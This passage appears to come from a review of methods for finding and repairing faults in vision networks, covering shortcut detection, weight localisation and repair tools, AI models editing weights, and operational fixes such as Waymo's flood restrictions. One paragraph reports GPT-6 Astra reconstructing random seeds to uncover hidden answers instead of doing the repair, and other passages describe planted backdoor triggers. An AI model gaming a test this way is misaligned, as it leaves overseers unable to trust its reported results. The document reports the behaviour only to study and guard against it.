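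*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that early networks for detecting COVID-19 had the same problem. Training images of the new disease were scarce. In the worst case, all the images with the disease come from one collection and all the others from another, so a network can "just learn to recognize datasets", as Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

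DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital isn't enough, because the shortcut may work there too. For example, hospitals everywhere tend to use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to stand. A network that recognised portable images could do well at every hospital and still fail for a seriously ill patient who walked in.

### Searching for shortcuts at scale

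Zech and colleagues suspected from the start that the hospital was the shortcut. Developers have mostly used saliency maps to find shortcuts that nobody suspects, but *RoentMod* (2025) points out that experts then have to review large sets of maps by hand. In a newer approach, software redraws a patient's X-ray with one factor changed, and the developer checks whether the diagnosis also changes.

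*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor of this kind for chest X-rays. It can change the patient's apparent age or sex, or the view, which is whether the rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The researchers report that the edited images can reveal shortcuts in a medical classifier and help reduce them. For example, if a diagnosis changes when only the view changes, the classifier is relying on the view, even if it scores well on ordinary test images.

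The method depends on the edit changing nothing else. When the researchers changed the view, a separate classifier recognised the new view 99.6 percent of the time, but its prediction of whether there was fluid around the lungs matched the original record only 72.6 percent of the time. Some of these mismatches are probably classifier errors. But if the edit sometimes adds or removes signs of disease, a diagnosis that changes after the edit may be correct.

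Developers can also look for groups of patients for whom the model does badly. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that finding such a group doesn't show whether the model relied on one shortcut or several, or lacked evidence of the disease. The method it proposes locates each recurring cue in the image, but someone still has to name the patient attributes to investigate.

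### Two scores for each weight

Once engineers have traced an error to the model, they may want to know which of its weights are responsible. *FairFLRep* (2025) explains that in ordinary software, a line of code is suspicious if many failing tests and few passing ones run it. The search for such lines is called fault localisation. But a network uses most of its weights for every input, so engineers need to measure how much each weight contributed to the error.

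Arachne, a repair tool that Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, gives two scores to each weight in the last layer. If *L* is the loss on the failing image, *w* is the weight and *o* is the output of the unit that feeds into it, the scores are:

effect on the loss = ∂*L* / ∂*w*

effect on the output = *o* × *w*

One measure of a weight's role in an unsafe output is how fast the error would change if the weight changed slightly. Another is how much the weight contributed to the network's answer.

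Suppose a network gives a stop sign an 80 percent probability of being a speed limit sign. With the usual loss function, the effect of a weight on the loss is then 0.8 × *o* for every weight that feeds the speed limit score. Here are three of them, with invented values:

| Weight | *o* | *w* | Effect on the loss | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
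| C | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Arachne discards C because B beats it on both scores, and keeps A and B because neither beats the other on both. The remaining weights form the Pareto front, which can include weights like A that don't score high on both. To save time, Arachne first limits the comparison to the weights with the largest effect on the loss, 20 for each failing image.

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on a deliberately undertrained network for German traffic signs. They counted a repair as successful if it corrected one misread sign without making any of 200 correct answers wrong. Arachne succeeded in 63 percent of 30 attempts. Choosing weights only by their effect on the loss succeeded in 27 percent, and choosing them at random never succeeded. The comparison somewhat favors Arachne, because the two alternatives could change only one weight per misread sign, while the Pareto front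 can contain several.

Arachne also calculates its scores from failing images only, so a weight that matters for every image can look suspicious. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes NeuRecoverLite, which reduces this problem by selecting weights that affected the failed cases but not the passed ones.

### Interventions, Shapley values and graphs

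Another way to find the responsible part is to change it and see what happens. CARE, a tool from Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, does this with each neuron, or unit, in the hidden layers. It fixes the neuron's output at a value β, runs many inputs through the network and averages the amount of misbehaviour *y*:

effect of neuron *x* = E[*y* | do(*x* = β)]

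Here "do" means that the tool sets the value directly instead of relying on inputs that produce it. CARE then keeps the 10 percent of neurons with the largest effect. In a small network that predicted incomes and slightly favoured one sex, this took 120 seconds and left 13 neurons, a few of which stood out.

Sun, Sun and colleagues describe methods based on gradients, such as Arachne's first score, as merely correlational. This is a little harsh, since a gradient also measures the effect of a very small change. CARE's real advantage is that it makes larger changes and averages over many inputs. Its weakness is that it changes one neuron at a time. If either of two neurons is enough to cause an error, switching off just one makes no difference, so CARE identifies neither as a cause.

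Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging the difference each neuron makes when the neurons are added in every possible order. In the example, whichever of the two neurons is added first causes the error, and the second adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 0.5.

The number of orders grows too quickly for an exact calculation in a real network, so SHARPEN, the method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses an approximation. It first finds the layers, then the neurons within them, whose contributions differ most between a faulty network and a clean one. On a large image network, this took 12 seconds, compared with 34,324 seconds (more than nine hours) for CARE.

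The tests of SHARPEN mainly involved backdoors, which are faults that an attacker plants by training a network to respond to a hidden trigger. One network misread any traffic sign with a small added patch as a 20 km/h limit. SHARPEN took about four seconds to locate the suspicious neurons, and changing them cut the attack's success rate by 99.9 percent. In another image network, changing the top-ranked neurons cut the success rate by 99.1 percent, while changing randomly chosen ones cut it by only 0.5 percent.

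These results are impressive, but a planted backdoor is unusually easy to trace because researchers can compare the network with its version from before the attack. A hospital whose nodule software has always missed a certain kind of nodule has no clean version to compare with. SHARPEN's approach would fit better when an update has made a model worse and the old version is still available.

DeepProv (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) represents the neurons that are active for an input, and the connections between them, as a graph. A second network learns to tell the graphs of normal inputs from those of inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, like the picture of a school bus that a network mistook for an ostrich. An explanation method then picks out the neurons and connections that distinguish the two. This shows only a correlation, because an altered image may activate many neurons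 that have nothing to do with the error. DeepProv therefore moves the identified neurons' outputs towards their normal values and checks whether the answers improve. Doing this in a single layer raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 55 percent on average.

### Naming what the network responds to

All these methods produce a list of weights or neurons, but a doctor or an engineer can't tell from the list what the network was responding to. Interpretability methods can add a name for it, such as "chest drain", that a person can check against the images.

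A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. At a given layer, a network describes an image with a list of numbers *x*. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions *D*, usually called features, and rewrites the list as a combination of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *Dz*

Most entries in *z* are zero, so only a few features are active at a time. A person or a language model then names a feature based on the images that activate it most strongly.

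Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* to find a shortcut in a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. To encourage this, they chose 1,152 training X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did.

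Their autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They took the 120 that best separated the two groups of patients and asked a language model to rate how likely each was to be a misleading cue. Without information about which patients had drains, the language model described feature 216 as a chest drain crossing the lung and rated it 9 out of 10. It also found features for heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

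A name is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the model. Fel and colleagues trained the classifier again with a penalty for relying on the directions they had derived from the suspicious features. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung and with and without a drain, and reported the worst of the four groups:

| Training | Accuracy in the worst group |
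|---|---|
| Drain always coincides with collapsed lung | 33.3% |
| Same data, with the penalty | About 56% or higher in the best versions |
| Balanced data, without the coincidence | 56.0% |

The improvement supports the idea that these directions carried the shortcut. But each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes the result by four percentage points. Removing the shortcut also did not make this a good classifier, since 56 percent is barely better than guessing.

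Researchers have begun to use sparse autoencoders on end-to-end driving models too, for example in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) argues that the explanations such models already give, through extra outputs or text, don't identify the internal features that the planner uses. If engineers could find those features, they could test these models the way they test software with separate parts. They would replay the red-light recording and check whether a "red light" feature was active. If it wasn't, they would switch it on and see whether the car now planned to stop. This test works only if the feature represents a red light and not, say, the brake lights that often appear below one.

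### Why a suspicious weight may not be the cause

Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that the weight with the largest effect on an output isn't necessarily the cause of the error. Suppose an early layer of the nodule software confuses blood vessels with nodules. A weight in the last layer passes the mistake on, so Arachne gives it high scores. Reducing the weight would remove the false mark, but the software would also miss some real nodules, because the same weight passes those on.

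Experiments on language models suggest that knowing where a model processes something is a poor guide to where to change it. *Causal tracing* locates a fact in a model by disrupting the input, then restoring the internal values at one place to see whether the right answer returns. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared tracing results with the success of edits at each place. The tracing results explained at most 3.2 percent of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

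Fel and colleagues found something similar in a classifier that identified birds by the background of the photograph. They tried the penalty on two directions that represented the background. One was the difference between the average internal values for land and water, and the other came from a detector trained to tell land from water. Accuracy in the worst group was about 90 percent with the first and about 80 percent with the second. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be the wrong one to change.

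To show that a group of weights is more than suspicious, engineers would need evidence of several kinds:

- Changing the weights corrects new failures of the same type, as well as the ones that led engineers to them.
- Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers doesn't.
- Copying the neurons' values from a correct run into a failing one removes the error, and copying them the other way produces it.
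- Unrelated outputs stay the same.

Comparing the results with changes to random neurons can change the conclusion. When SHARPEN reduced racial bias in an income model, changing the top-ranked neurons cut the bias by 91 percent, but changing random ones still cut it by 36 percent, so a good part of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right neurons.

Weights that pass all these tests may still not be the original cause of an unsafe output. The weights in the hospital's nodule software didn't change when the new scanner arrived, so they can't explain why the software started to miss nodules, although changing them might solve the problem. The drain classifier's weights did encode its shortcut, but the classifier learned that shortcut from the training data. If the developer corrects only the weights and later trains a new version on the same X-rays, the shortcut will probably come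 back.

Some faults are in the training procedure, such as an unsuitable loss function or too few passes through the data. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that look for these faults. The best specialised tool found 31 percent of them on average when measured against the one known fix for each faulty model, and 61 percent when other changes that worked just as well also counted. GPT-4, a general language model that is now several years old, found 91 percent. Many of the tools' apparent mistakes were therefore equally good alternatives, and a developer can choose among them by cost and the risk of breaking something else.

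## Repairing a model by changing its weights

Once engineers have a list of suspicious weights, they can try to correct the model by changing only those. The repair should fix the failures they have found and new ones of the same kind, keep the outputs that were already right, and change the model as little as possible. Engineers could instead retrain the whole model, but Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) point out in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that the original training data may be lost or may be private medical records that the developer can't keep. Retraining can also change a model in arbitrary ways and introduce new faults.

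### A repair with two weights

Suppose the last layer of a car's vision system receives two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, for each part of an image and calculates a score:

pedestrian score = 0.5*x*₁ − 0.4*x*₂

If the score is above zero, the car treats that part of the image as a pedestrian. A real pedestrian produces the numbers (1, 2) and scores 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the system misses them. The engineers want a score of at least +0.1, which is an increase of 0.4. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is a multiple of the input itself:

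change = 0.4 × (1, 2) / (1² + 2²) = (0.08, 0.16)

The new weights are 0.58 and −0.24, and the pedestrian now scores 0.58 − 0.48 = +0.1.

But the repair has caused a regression. A patch of background with the numbers (0.4, 0.9) correctly scored −0.16 with the old weights. With the new weights it scores 0.232 − 0.216 = +0.016, so the car may now brake unnecessarily.

To prevent this, the engineers can also require the background patch to score −0.05 or less. If the changes to the two weights are *a* and *b*, the requirements are:

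*a* + 2*b* ≥ 0.4

0.4*a* + 0.9*b* ≤ 0.11

The smallest change that meets both conditions is (1.4, −0.5), which is about eight times as large as the first change. It has to be large because the two inputs are similar. The second number is 2 times the first for the pedestrian and 2.25 times for the background, so almost any change that raises one score also raises the other.

Even this repair protects only the background patch the engineers listed. Another patch, with the numbers (1, 1.5), originally scored −0.1 but scores +0.22 after the small repair and +0.55 after the large one. A real last layer has hundreds or thousands of inputs, which makes it easier to separate a pedestrian from the background, but engineers also have far more images to protect.

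### Searching for new weights

The calculation is harder for weights in earlier layers, because changing one can switch later units on or off. After choosing the suspicious weights, Arachne therefore finds new values by trial and error, using a procedure called differential evolution. It starts with a set of candidate values, combines and alters them into new ones, and keeps those that work better.

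Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *REPTRAN*, adapted the approach to transformers, the type of network behind language models and many newer vision systems. Their tool, RepTran, rates each candidate by its fitness:

fitness = average of *S* over the correct images + α × average of *S* over the failing images

*S* is 1 if the repaired model gets an image right and 1 / (1 + *L*) if it doesn't, where *L* is the loss. A near miss therefore scores higher than a confident mistake, so the search can make progress before any answer changes.

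This formula strongly favours fixing failures over avoiding regressions. Ishimoto and colleagues set α to 10 in their main tests. With 20 failing images and 1,000 correct ones, fixing a failure can add up to 10/20 = 0.5 to the fitness, while breaking a correct image lowers it by at most 1/1,000 = 0.001. One repair would therefore offset roughly 500 regressions. With α set to 1, the ratio would still be 50 to 1, which may be why they found no significant difference when they varied α between 1 and 10.

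Researchers tested RepTran on a model that classified small everyday photographs with 91 percent accuracy on one collection and 86 percent on another. In each of 18 tests, they targeted one type of error, such as mistaking one particular class for another. They repaired the model using 14 to 56 images it had misclassified, then measured the results on new images.

| Method | Weights changed | New failures fixed | Correct images broken |
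|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random choice of weights | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |

The poor result for random weights shows that the choice of weights matters. However, RepTran's lead over Arachne comes mainly from changing more weights. When Ishimoto and colleagues modified Arachne to change 472 weights, as many as RepTran, it did almost as well.

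The percentages also make the regressions look milder than they are, because a model has far more correct answers than failures before the repair. In its best test, RepTran fixed 20 of 21 new failures but introduced errors on about 82 images that the model used to get right. In the test with the most regressions, it fixed about 12 of 13 failures and introduced about 490 errors. Ishimoto and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable, but in a car or a hospital it would be reasonable only if the old errors were much more dangerous than the new ones.

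### Weighing errors by risk

A method called Distributed Repair takes this difference in danger into account. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2026), it looks for suspicious weights and a patch separately for each type of error, then combines the patches based on how risky each error is. Its developers tested it on BDD100K, a collection of driving images.

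Suppose the engineers give a missed pedestrian a risk of 10 and a car mistaken for a truck a risk of 1. A patch corrects 20 confusions between cars and trucks but makes the system miss 3 more pedestrians. The number of errors falls by 17, but the total risk rises:

change in risk = 3 × 10 − 20 × 1 = +10

The engineers would reject this patch. If they had given a missed pedestrian a risk of 5, the total would have fallen by 5 and they would have accepted it. The decision therefore depends on how much worse the engineers judge one error to be than another, and the company should be able to defend that judgement to a regulator.

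You et al. also tested Distributed Repair on ordinary photographs, treating vehicles as the more important classes. It was in the lowest group of methods for overall accuracy. That measure isn't a fair test of the method's purpose, though, because it counts every error equally.

### Repairs with a guarantee

A search may miss a repair that exists. Linear programming, a standard method, avoids this problem. It finds the smallest change that satisfies a list of requirements, like the two inequalities for the pedestrian and the background, or proves that no such change exists.

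The method works directly on the last layer of a network. To repair earlier layers, Sotoudeh and Thakur run two copies of the network side by side. The first copy keeps its original weights and determines which units are on. The second copy uses those on and off settings to calculate the output, and the repair changes only this copy's weights. Since these changes can't switch units on or off, the output changes linearly with the weights of any one layer. Because the repaired system needs both copies, it is no longer an ordinary network and requires up to twice as much calculation.

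For a list of specific inputs, the method guarantees that:

- every listed input gets the required output;
- no smaller change to the same layer of the two-copy network would achieve this;
- if the method reports that no such repair exists for that layer, none does.

"Smallest" can mean either the smallest total change across the weights or the smallest maximum change to any one weight. In the pedestrian example, changing only the second weight, by 0.2, gives the smallest total, and raising both weights by 0.133 gives the smallest maximum. Both repairs also make the model classify the first background patch as a pedestrian, so a guarantee that the change is minimal does not rule out regressions.

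The method can also cover infinitely many inputs if engineers can describe them as a region. For example, the straight line between a clear image of a handwritten digit and a foggy one includes every amount of fog in between. In networks whose units output either their total input or zero, the line breaks into segments on which the network's output changes at a constant rate, so engineers need to check the requirement only at the ends of each segment. In practice, the calculation is feasible for lines and flat two-dimensional slices, but not for regions with more dimensions.

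Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the method on three tasks:

| Task | Inputs covered by the guarantee | Effect on similar inputs outside the guarantee | Effect on inputs the network handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that are hard to recognise | 752 images | Not measured | Accuracy fell by 5.3 points |
| Foggy handwritten digits | 100 lines from clear to foggy | Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 62.4% | Accuracy fell by 2.4 points |
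| Aircraft collision avoidance | 10 two-dimensional slices | 5,176 of 5,466 violations corrected | None of 5,466 broken |

They compared these results with fine-tuning, which continues the network's training on the new examples. On the photographs, fine-tuning also corrected all 752 images but reduced accuracy on ordinary ones by 13 to 15 points. On the foggy digits, the better of two fine-tuning settings reached 79.5 percent on new foggy images and lowered accuracy on clear ones by 3.2 points. This is arguably better than the provable repair, although it came with no guarantee. The other setting lowered accuracy by 31 points, so fine-tuning was much more sensitive to the engineers' choices. Provable repair also depends on which layer the engineers choose. The result for photographs comes from the best layer, and repairing earlier layers could do far more damage.

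In the aircraft task, the network had to satisfy a formal specification, a mathematically exact rule that must hold for every input in a region. The network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and recommends one of five manoeuvres. In certain situations, the rule allows only two of them. The region has five dimensions, too many for the method, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten slices through it. The repaired network provably obeys the rule on those slices, but the proof does not cover other inputs, and the network still broke the rule at 290 of the other points they tested.

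A formal specification is much harder to write for a model that takes camera images, because nobody can describe every image of a pedestrian as a region of pixel values. Engineers could require the model to give the right answer for one photograph under every amount of fog. But a proof that the model meets this requirement would not cover a different pedestrian in the same fog.

Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran with PRoViT, a newer provable method for vision transformers. With linear programming alone, PRoViT hit a 30-minute time limit in 5 of the 9 tests on the collection with more classes. When PRoViT briefly fine-tuned the model before the linear programming, it fixed 5 percent more failures than RepTran on average and broke 20 percent fewer correct images, but took about 50 percent longer. RepTran needs only about eight minutes, so the extra time would hardly matter for a safety-critical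 repair. The images that PRoViT broke were often ones that RepTran left intact, so engineers can't assume that two methods with similar scores have the same side effects.

### Sixteen methods on the same data

Developers usually test a repair method on data they chose themselves, and some have used the test images during the repair, which inflates the results. You et al. therefore ran 16 methods under the same conditions. They used one image collection of handwritten digits, one of faces and three of everyday objects, and kept separate images for making each repair, selecting the best version and testing it.

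Repair methods differ in how much of the network they change. Whole-model methods mostly retrain the network or continue its training. Layer methods change a layer or a section, often with some form of proof. Neuron methods, which include Arachne and CARE, change the weights of selected neurons.

| | Whole model | Layer | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 14.82% | 5.99% | 7.32% |
| Test images that became wrong | 1.94% | 0.94% | 1.72% |
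| Relative change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |

The first two rows are percentages of different totals. Suppose a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right. An average neuron method would fix 7.32 percent of the 1,000 errors, or about 73, but introduce errors on 1.72 percent of all 10,000 images, or 172, for a net increase of about 99 errors. This is only a rough illustration, because the averages combine very different models, but it agrees well with the measured fall in accuracy.

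Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset fixed more than 5 percent of the errors without reducing accuracy, and 10 of those 11 involved whole-model methods. Methods that changed a network more also tended to introduce more new errors. Editable Training, one of these methods, fixed 36 percent of errors but caused new errors on 12 percent of the test images. GenMuNN, the most conservative method, caused almost no new errors but fixed almost nothing.

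Results also got worse as networks grew. Apricot, which trains 20 extra models to guide changes to the original's weights, fixed over 70 percent of the errors in a small network that recognizes digits. It fixed 2.6 percent in a larger network, and in the largest it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent. Arachne fixed only about 0.3 percent of the largest network's errors. That network had 249 layers, so it was closer than the others to what a car or hospital would use.

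The two studies measured different things, so these figures don't contradict RepTran's success rate of 74.7 percent. Ishimoto and colleagues counted only errors of the type they had targeted, such as one class mistaken for another, while You and colleagues counted all of a model's errors, most of which are unrelated. Changing a few weights may therefore be a reasonable way to correct one type of confusion, but it is a poor way to make a model more accurate in general. It may suit a hospital whose model makes one dangerous type of error, provided the hospital can tolerate the regressions.

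Measuring accuracy also misses some side effects of repair. Arachne tended to make networks easier to fool with small changes to an image. A layer method called 3M-DNN increased the gap in error rates between racial groups by 44 percent in the network that analysed faces.

INNER, a neuron method that relies on interpretability, identifies the internal features that lead to wrong answers and adjusts the responsible neurons so that their features resemble those behind correct answers. It fixed more errors than Arachne and the other search-based methods, and it reduced the racial gap in the face network by 34 percent. But it was also among the worst methods for regressions. Identifying the features behind the errors helped to fix them but didn't protect the correct answers that depended on the same neurons.

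### AI models that edit weights

In November 2026, several research groups tested whether general-purpose AI models could repair a network by changing its weights. The AI model reads the weights, writes short programs to analyse them and changes some of the values, without retraining the network. Researchers call this weight-space programming.

It works best when the fault has an exact remedy. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 vision models with faults that can arise when engineers move a model to a new system. For example, suppose a hospital's new software inverts the brightness of each image, so that a pixel *x* arrives as *x*′ = 1 − *x*. If a unit in the first layer used to calculate *wx* + *b*, the same result is now:

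*w*(1 − *x*′) + *b* = −*wx*′ + (*w* + *b*)

Reversing the sign of the weight and adding *w* to the constant therefore restores the model. Turning the image the right way round would be even simpler, but the person responsible for the model may not control the software that sends the images.

Claude could run each model at most 50 times, and in most rounds it didn't know whether there was a fault. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound ones alone. Diagnosis was the difficult part, since Claude repaired the model in 115 of the 124 cases where its diagnosis was correct and in none where it was wrong.

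Li and colleagues then wrote an ordinary script based on what they had learned from Claude's solutions. The script repaired 30 of 48 models and Claude had repaired 33 of the same 48, so an AI model adds little once engineers know what faults to expect. On five new types of fault, Claude repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. The researchers deliberately chose faults that the script didn't cover, which makes the comparison one-sided, but a hospital could also encounter faults that its script doesn't cover.

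All 12 faults that Claude missed were in models with no reliable record of their normal internal values. When the researchers supplied such a record for one of these models, Claude repaired 8 of 12 faulty versions instead of 4. A manufacturer could store this record with every model it releases, at little cost. Even so, Claude tended to stop after finding one fault, so it could miss a small fault in a model that also had a large one.

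Mistakes a network has learned from data are harder to repair than these, because they usually have no exact fix. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 138 repairs of small networks. It succeeded in all 59 where the weights alone determined the right answer, but in only 25 of the 79 where success depended on photographs it hadn't seen.

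In many of the failed tasks, someone had further trained a cat and dog breed classifier on wrongly labelled photographs, and Astra had to undo the damage without seeing any photographs. In the largest set of these tasks, it succeeded 12 times out of 43. It estimated the size of the correction by judgement every time and never ran the repaired network. Across all tasks that depended on unseen photographs, Astra failed 41 percent of the time when it didn't run a network and 20 percent when it did. The tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that running the network would have helped, but doing so is an easy precaution.

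Newer models are much better. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani took 30 cases from the tasks where Astra had done worst. Astra had passed 13 of them, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29. Choosing the older model's worst tasks exaggerates the improvement, since it might have passed some of the failed cases on a second attempt. But on the 15 cases that depended on unseen photographs, the number passed rose from 1 to 14, which is hard to explain by luck. The remaining question is whether the newer model would do as well on larger networks, because the trained networks in this study had at most about 400,000 weights.

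An AI model may also pass a test without doing the repair. In early versions of some tasks, Astra tried 25 times to reconstruct the random numbers the researchers had used to generate the networks' starting weights, which could reveal the hidden answers. It succeeded 15 times. The researchers excluded these results and rebuilt the tasks. A company that uses an AI model to repair its software should keep the test data, and anything else that could reveal the answers, where the model can't access it.

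In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) tested five AI models on requests a developer might make, such as stopping a network from confusing two classes or correcting its errors on sketches. For these repairs, the AI model received the network's responses to eight images it got wrong and to 64 images whose results had to stay the same, but not the images themselves.

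In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 5.5's edits usually resembled the pedestrian repair. In over 90 percent of cases, it mainly changed the last layer, raising the weights for the right class and lowering those for the wrong one on the few features that best distinguished the failing images from the others.

Ropinski and Kranz also developed a way to make networks easier to repair later. During training, their method repeatedly simulates an edit of this kind and penalises the network if the edit fails on new images or changes unrelated answers. In one task involving confusions among 30 classes, the method raised GPT-6 Astra's net score from 0.46 to 0.79 and Claude's from 0.44 to 0.74. In four of nine settings, ordinary networks were already easy to edit and the method added little. The training also has to happen before the failure appears, so it can't help with a product already in use.

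Side effects remain a problem here too. Li and colleagues note that networks in this study were three to four points less accurate after an edit. For a car's pedestrian detector, that would be a very large loss of accuracy in exchange for correcting one kind of confusion.

### How much of this applies to cars and hospitals

Very little of the evidence comes from real driving or medical systems. Distributed Repair used driving images, and Arachne used traffic signs with a deliberately undertrained network. The collision-avoidance network is for aircraft and has only 13,350 weights. The other repair experiments described here used digits, faces, animals and everyday objects. None of these experiments put a repaired model in a car or measured what happened to patients.

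There is even less evidence on repairing medical models this way. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) mentions a study by Nusrat and Nusrat, who planted flaws in small clinical networks through the training data. A language model repaired most of the flaws by changing a few weights, whereas fine-tuning changed nearly all the weights. This is encouraging because the networks had learned the flaws from data, as they would learn a shortcut. But the number of weights changed is a poor measure of safety. RepTran changed about 0.01 percent of the weights in the part of the network it targeted and still made hundreds of correct answers wrong in one test. *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging* (2026) covers a different task, in which language models write new classifiers from textbook knowledge instead of repairing existing ones.

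None of these studies reports weight repair being used in a deployed car or medical device. You and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners gave two reasons why industry hasn't adopted the methods. They don't trust the results because each method is tested differently, and they fear that a repair will damage something other than accuracy, such as fairness or the behaviour that users have learned to expect. This fear is especially relevant to hospitals, where a doctor who has learned when to distrust the old nodule software may not recognise the new mistakes of a repaired version, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

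## Correcting behaviour without editing individual weights

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed and drove in. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. Waymo had no corrected software to install, but that same day it restricted where its cars could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A restriction like this is the fastest correction available. Moving a threshold, adding a rule and retraining generally take longer, but unlike weight-level repair, they don't require finding the responsible weights.

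### Restricting where the system operates

Waymo used weather controls and changes to its maps to keep its 3,791 driverless cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The driving software stayed the same, so a car that came to a flood could still drive into it. On 6 May, 16 days after the incident, Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

Two weeks later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour, and another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. Waymo's weather monitoring relies partly on those alerts, according to The Next Web, so nothing had triggered the restriction. Restrictions usually fail this way, with the old behaviour reappearing in a place or at a time they don't cover.

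Waymo then restricted its cars much more broadly. It halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without service since late April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area in November because of heavy rain and local flooding. Stopping the cars prevents this kind of accident, but passengers lose the service in every bad storm. Regulators can impose restrictions too. California's barred Waymo from state freeways, according to Chen's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (2026).

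The hospital with the new scanner could likewise stop sending that scanner's images to the nodule software. Radiologists would read them unaided from the same afternoon, which would take more work.

### Moving an alarm threshold

Changing an alarm threshold takes minutes. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 5 percent develop sepsis, and its alarm misses too many of them. The hospital lowers the threshold, with these invented but realistic results:

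| | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 76% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Sepsis cases caught | 300 | 380 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 200 | 120 |
| False alarms | 950 | 1,900 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 24% | 17% |

The hospital catches 80 more cases but has 950 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra case. The change is worthwhile only if missing a case of sepsis is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Most doctors would say it is, but the averages in the last row make the change look better than it is, because only 8 percent of the 1,030 additional alarms are correct.

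Alarm fatigue could also cancel the benefit. If nurses acted on 80 percent of true alarms before the change, they have to act on at least 63 percent afterwards to respond to as many cases as before. A rate below 63 percent is the clearest sign that the change has failed, and the hospital may need several weeks of records to measure it.

Adjusting the threshold also doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients. If the model gives low scores to septic patients without a fever, the hospital can catch them only by lowering the threshold for everyone.

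### Rules and runtime monitors

A rule overrides the model in a situation that engineers can describe. The San Antonio car had detected the water, so a rule to stop might have been enough. But the software would need to distinguish a deep flood from a wet road, because a car that stops for a puddle on a fast road could cause a crash. An engineer can write such a rule in a day, but measuring how often it makes cars stop needlessly takes much longer.

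Waymo's cars have a broader version of this. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if a path breaks one or risks a collision. The company calls it a "hard backstop" but doesn't report how often it intervenes or how often it does so needlessly. The system also didn't keep the cars out of the floods, possibly because driving slowly through water breaks no traffic law and causes no collision.

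A small network can be mathematically guaranteed to follow a rule. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that enforces rules such as an aircraft network never giving its highest score to "clear of conflict" in certain situations. The tool splits the range of possible inputs into smaller regions and tries to prove that the network behaves correctly in each. Where the proof fails, it makes a version of the network in which a few neurons have fixed outputs, and checks that version. A gate then sends each input to the right version. This succeeded in 95 to 98 percent of attempts, depending on the type of network, and took between two and seven minutes on average. The corrected networks behaved like the originals 97.5 percent of the time. Because the tool proves its result region by region, it can cover a whole range of aircraft positions,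 whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's weight repair covered only thin slices of such a range. Both methods need an exact rule.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

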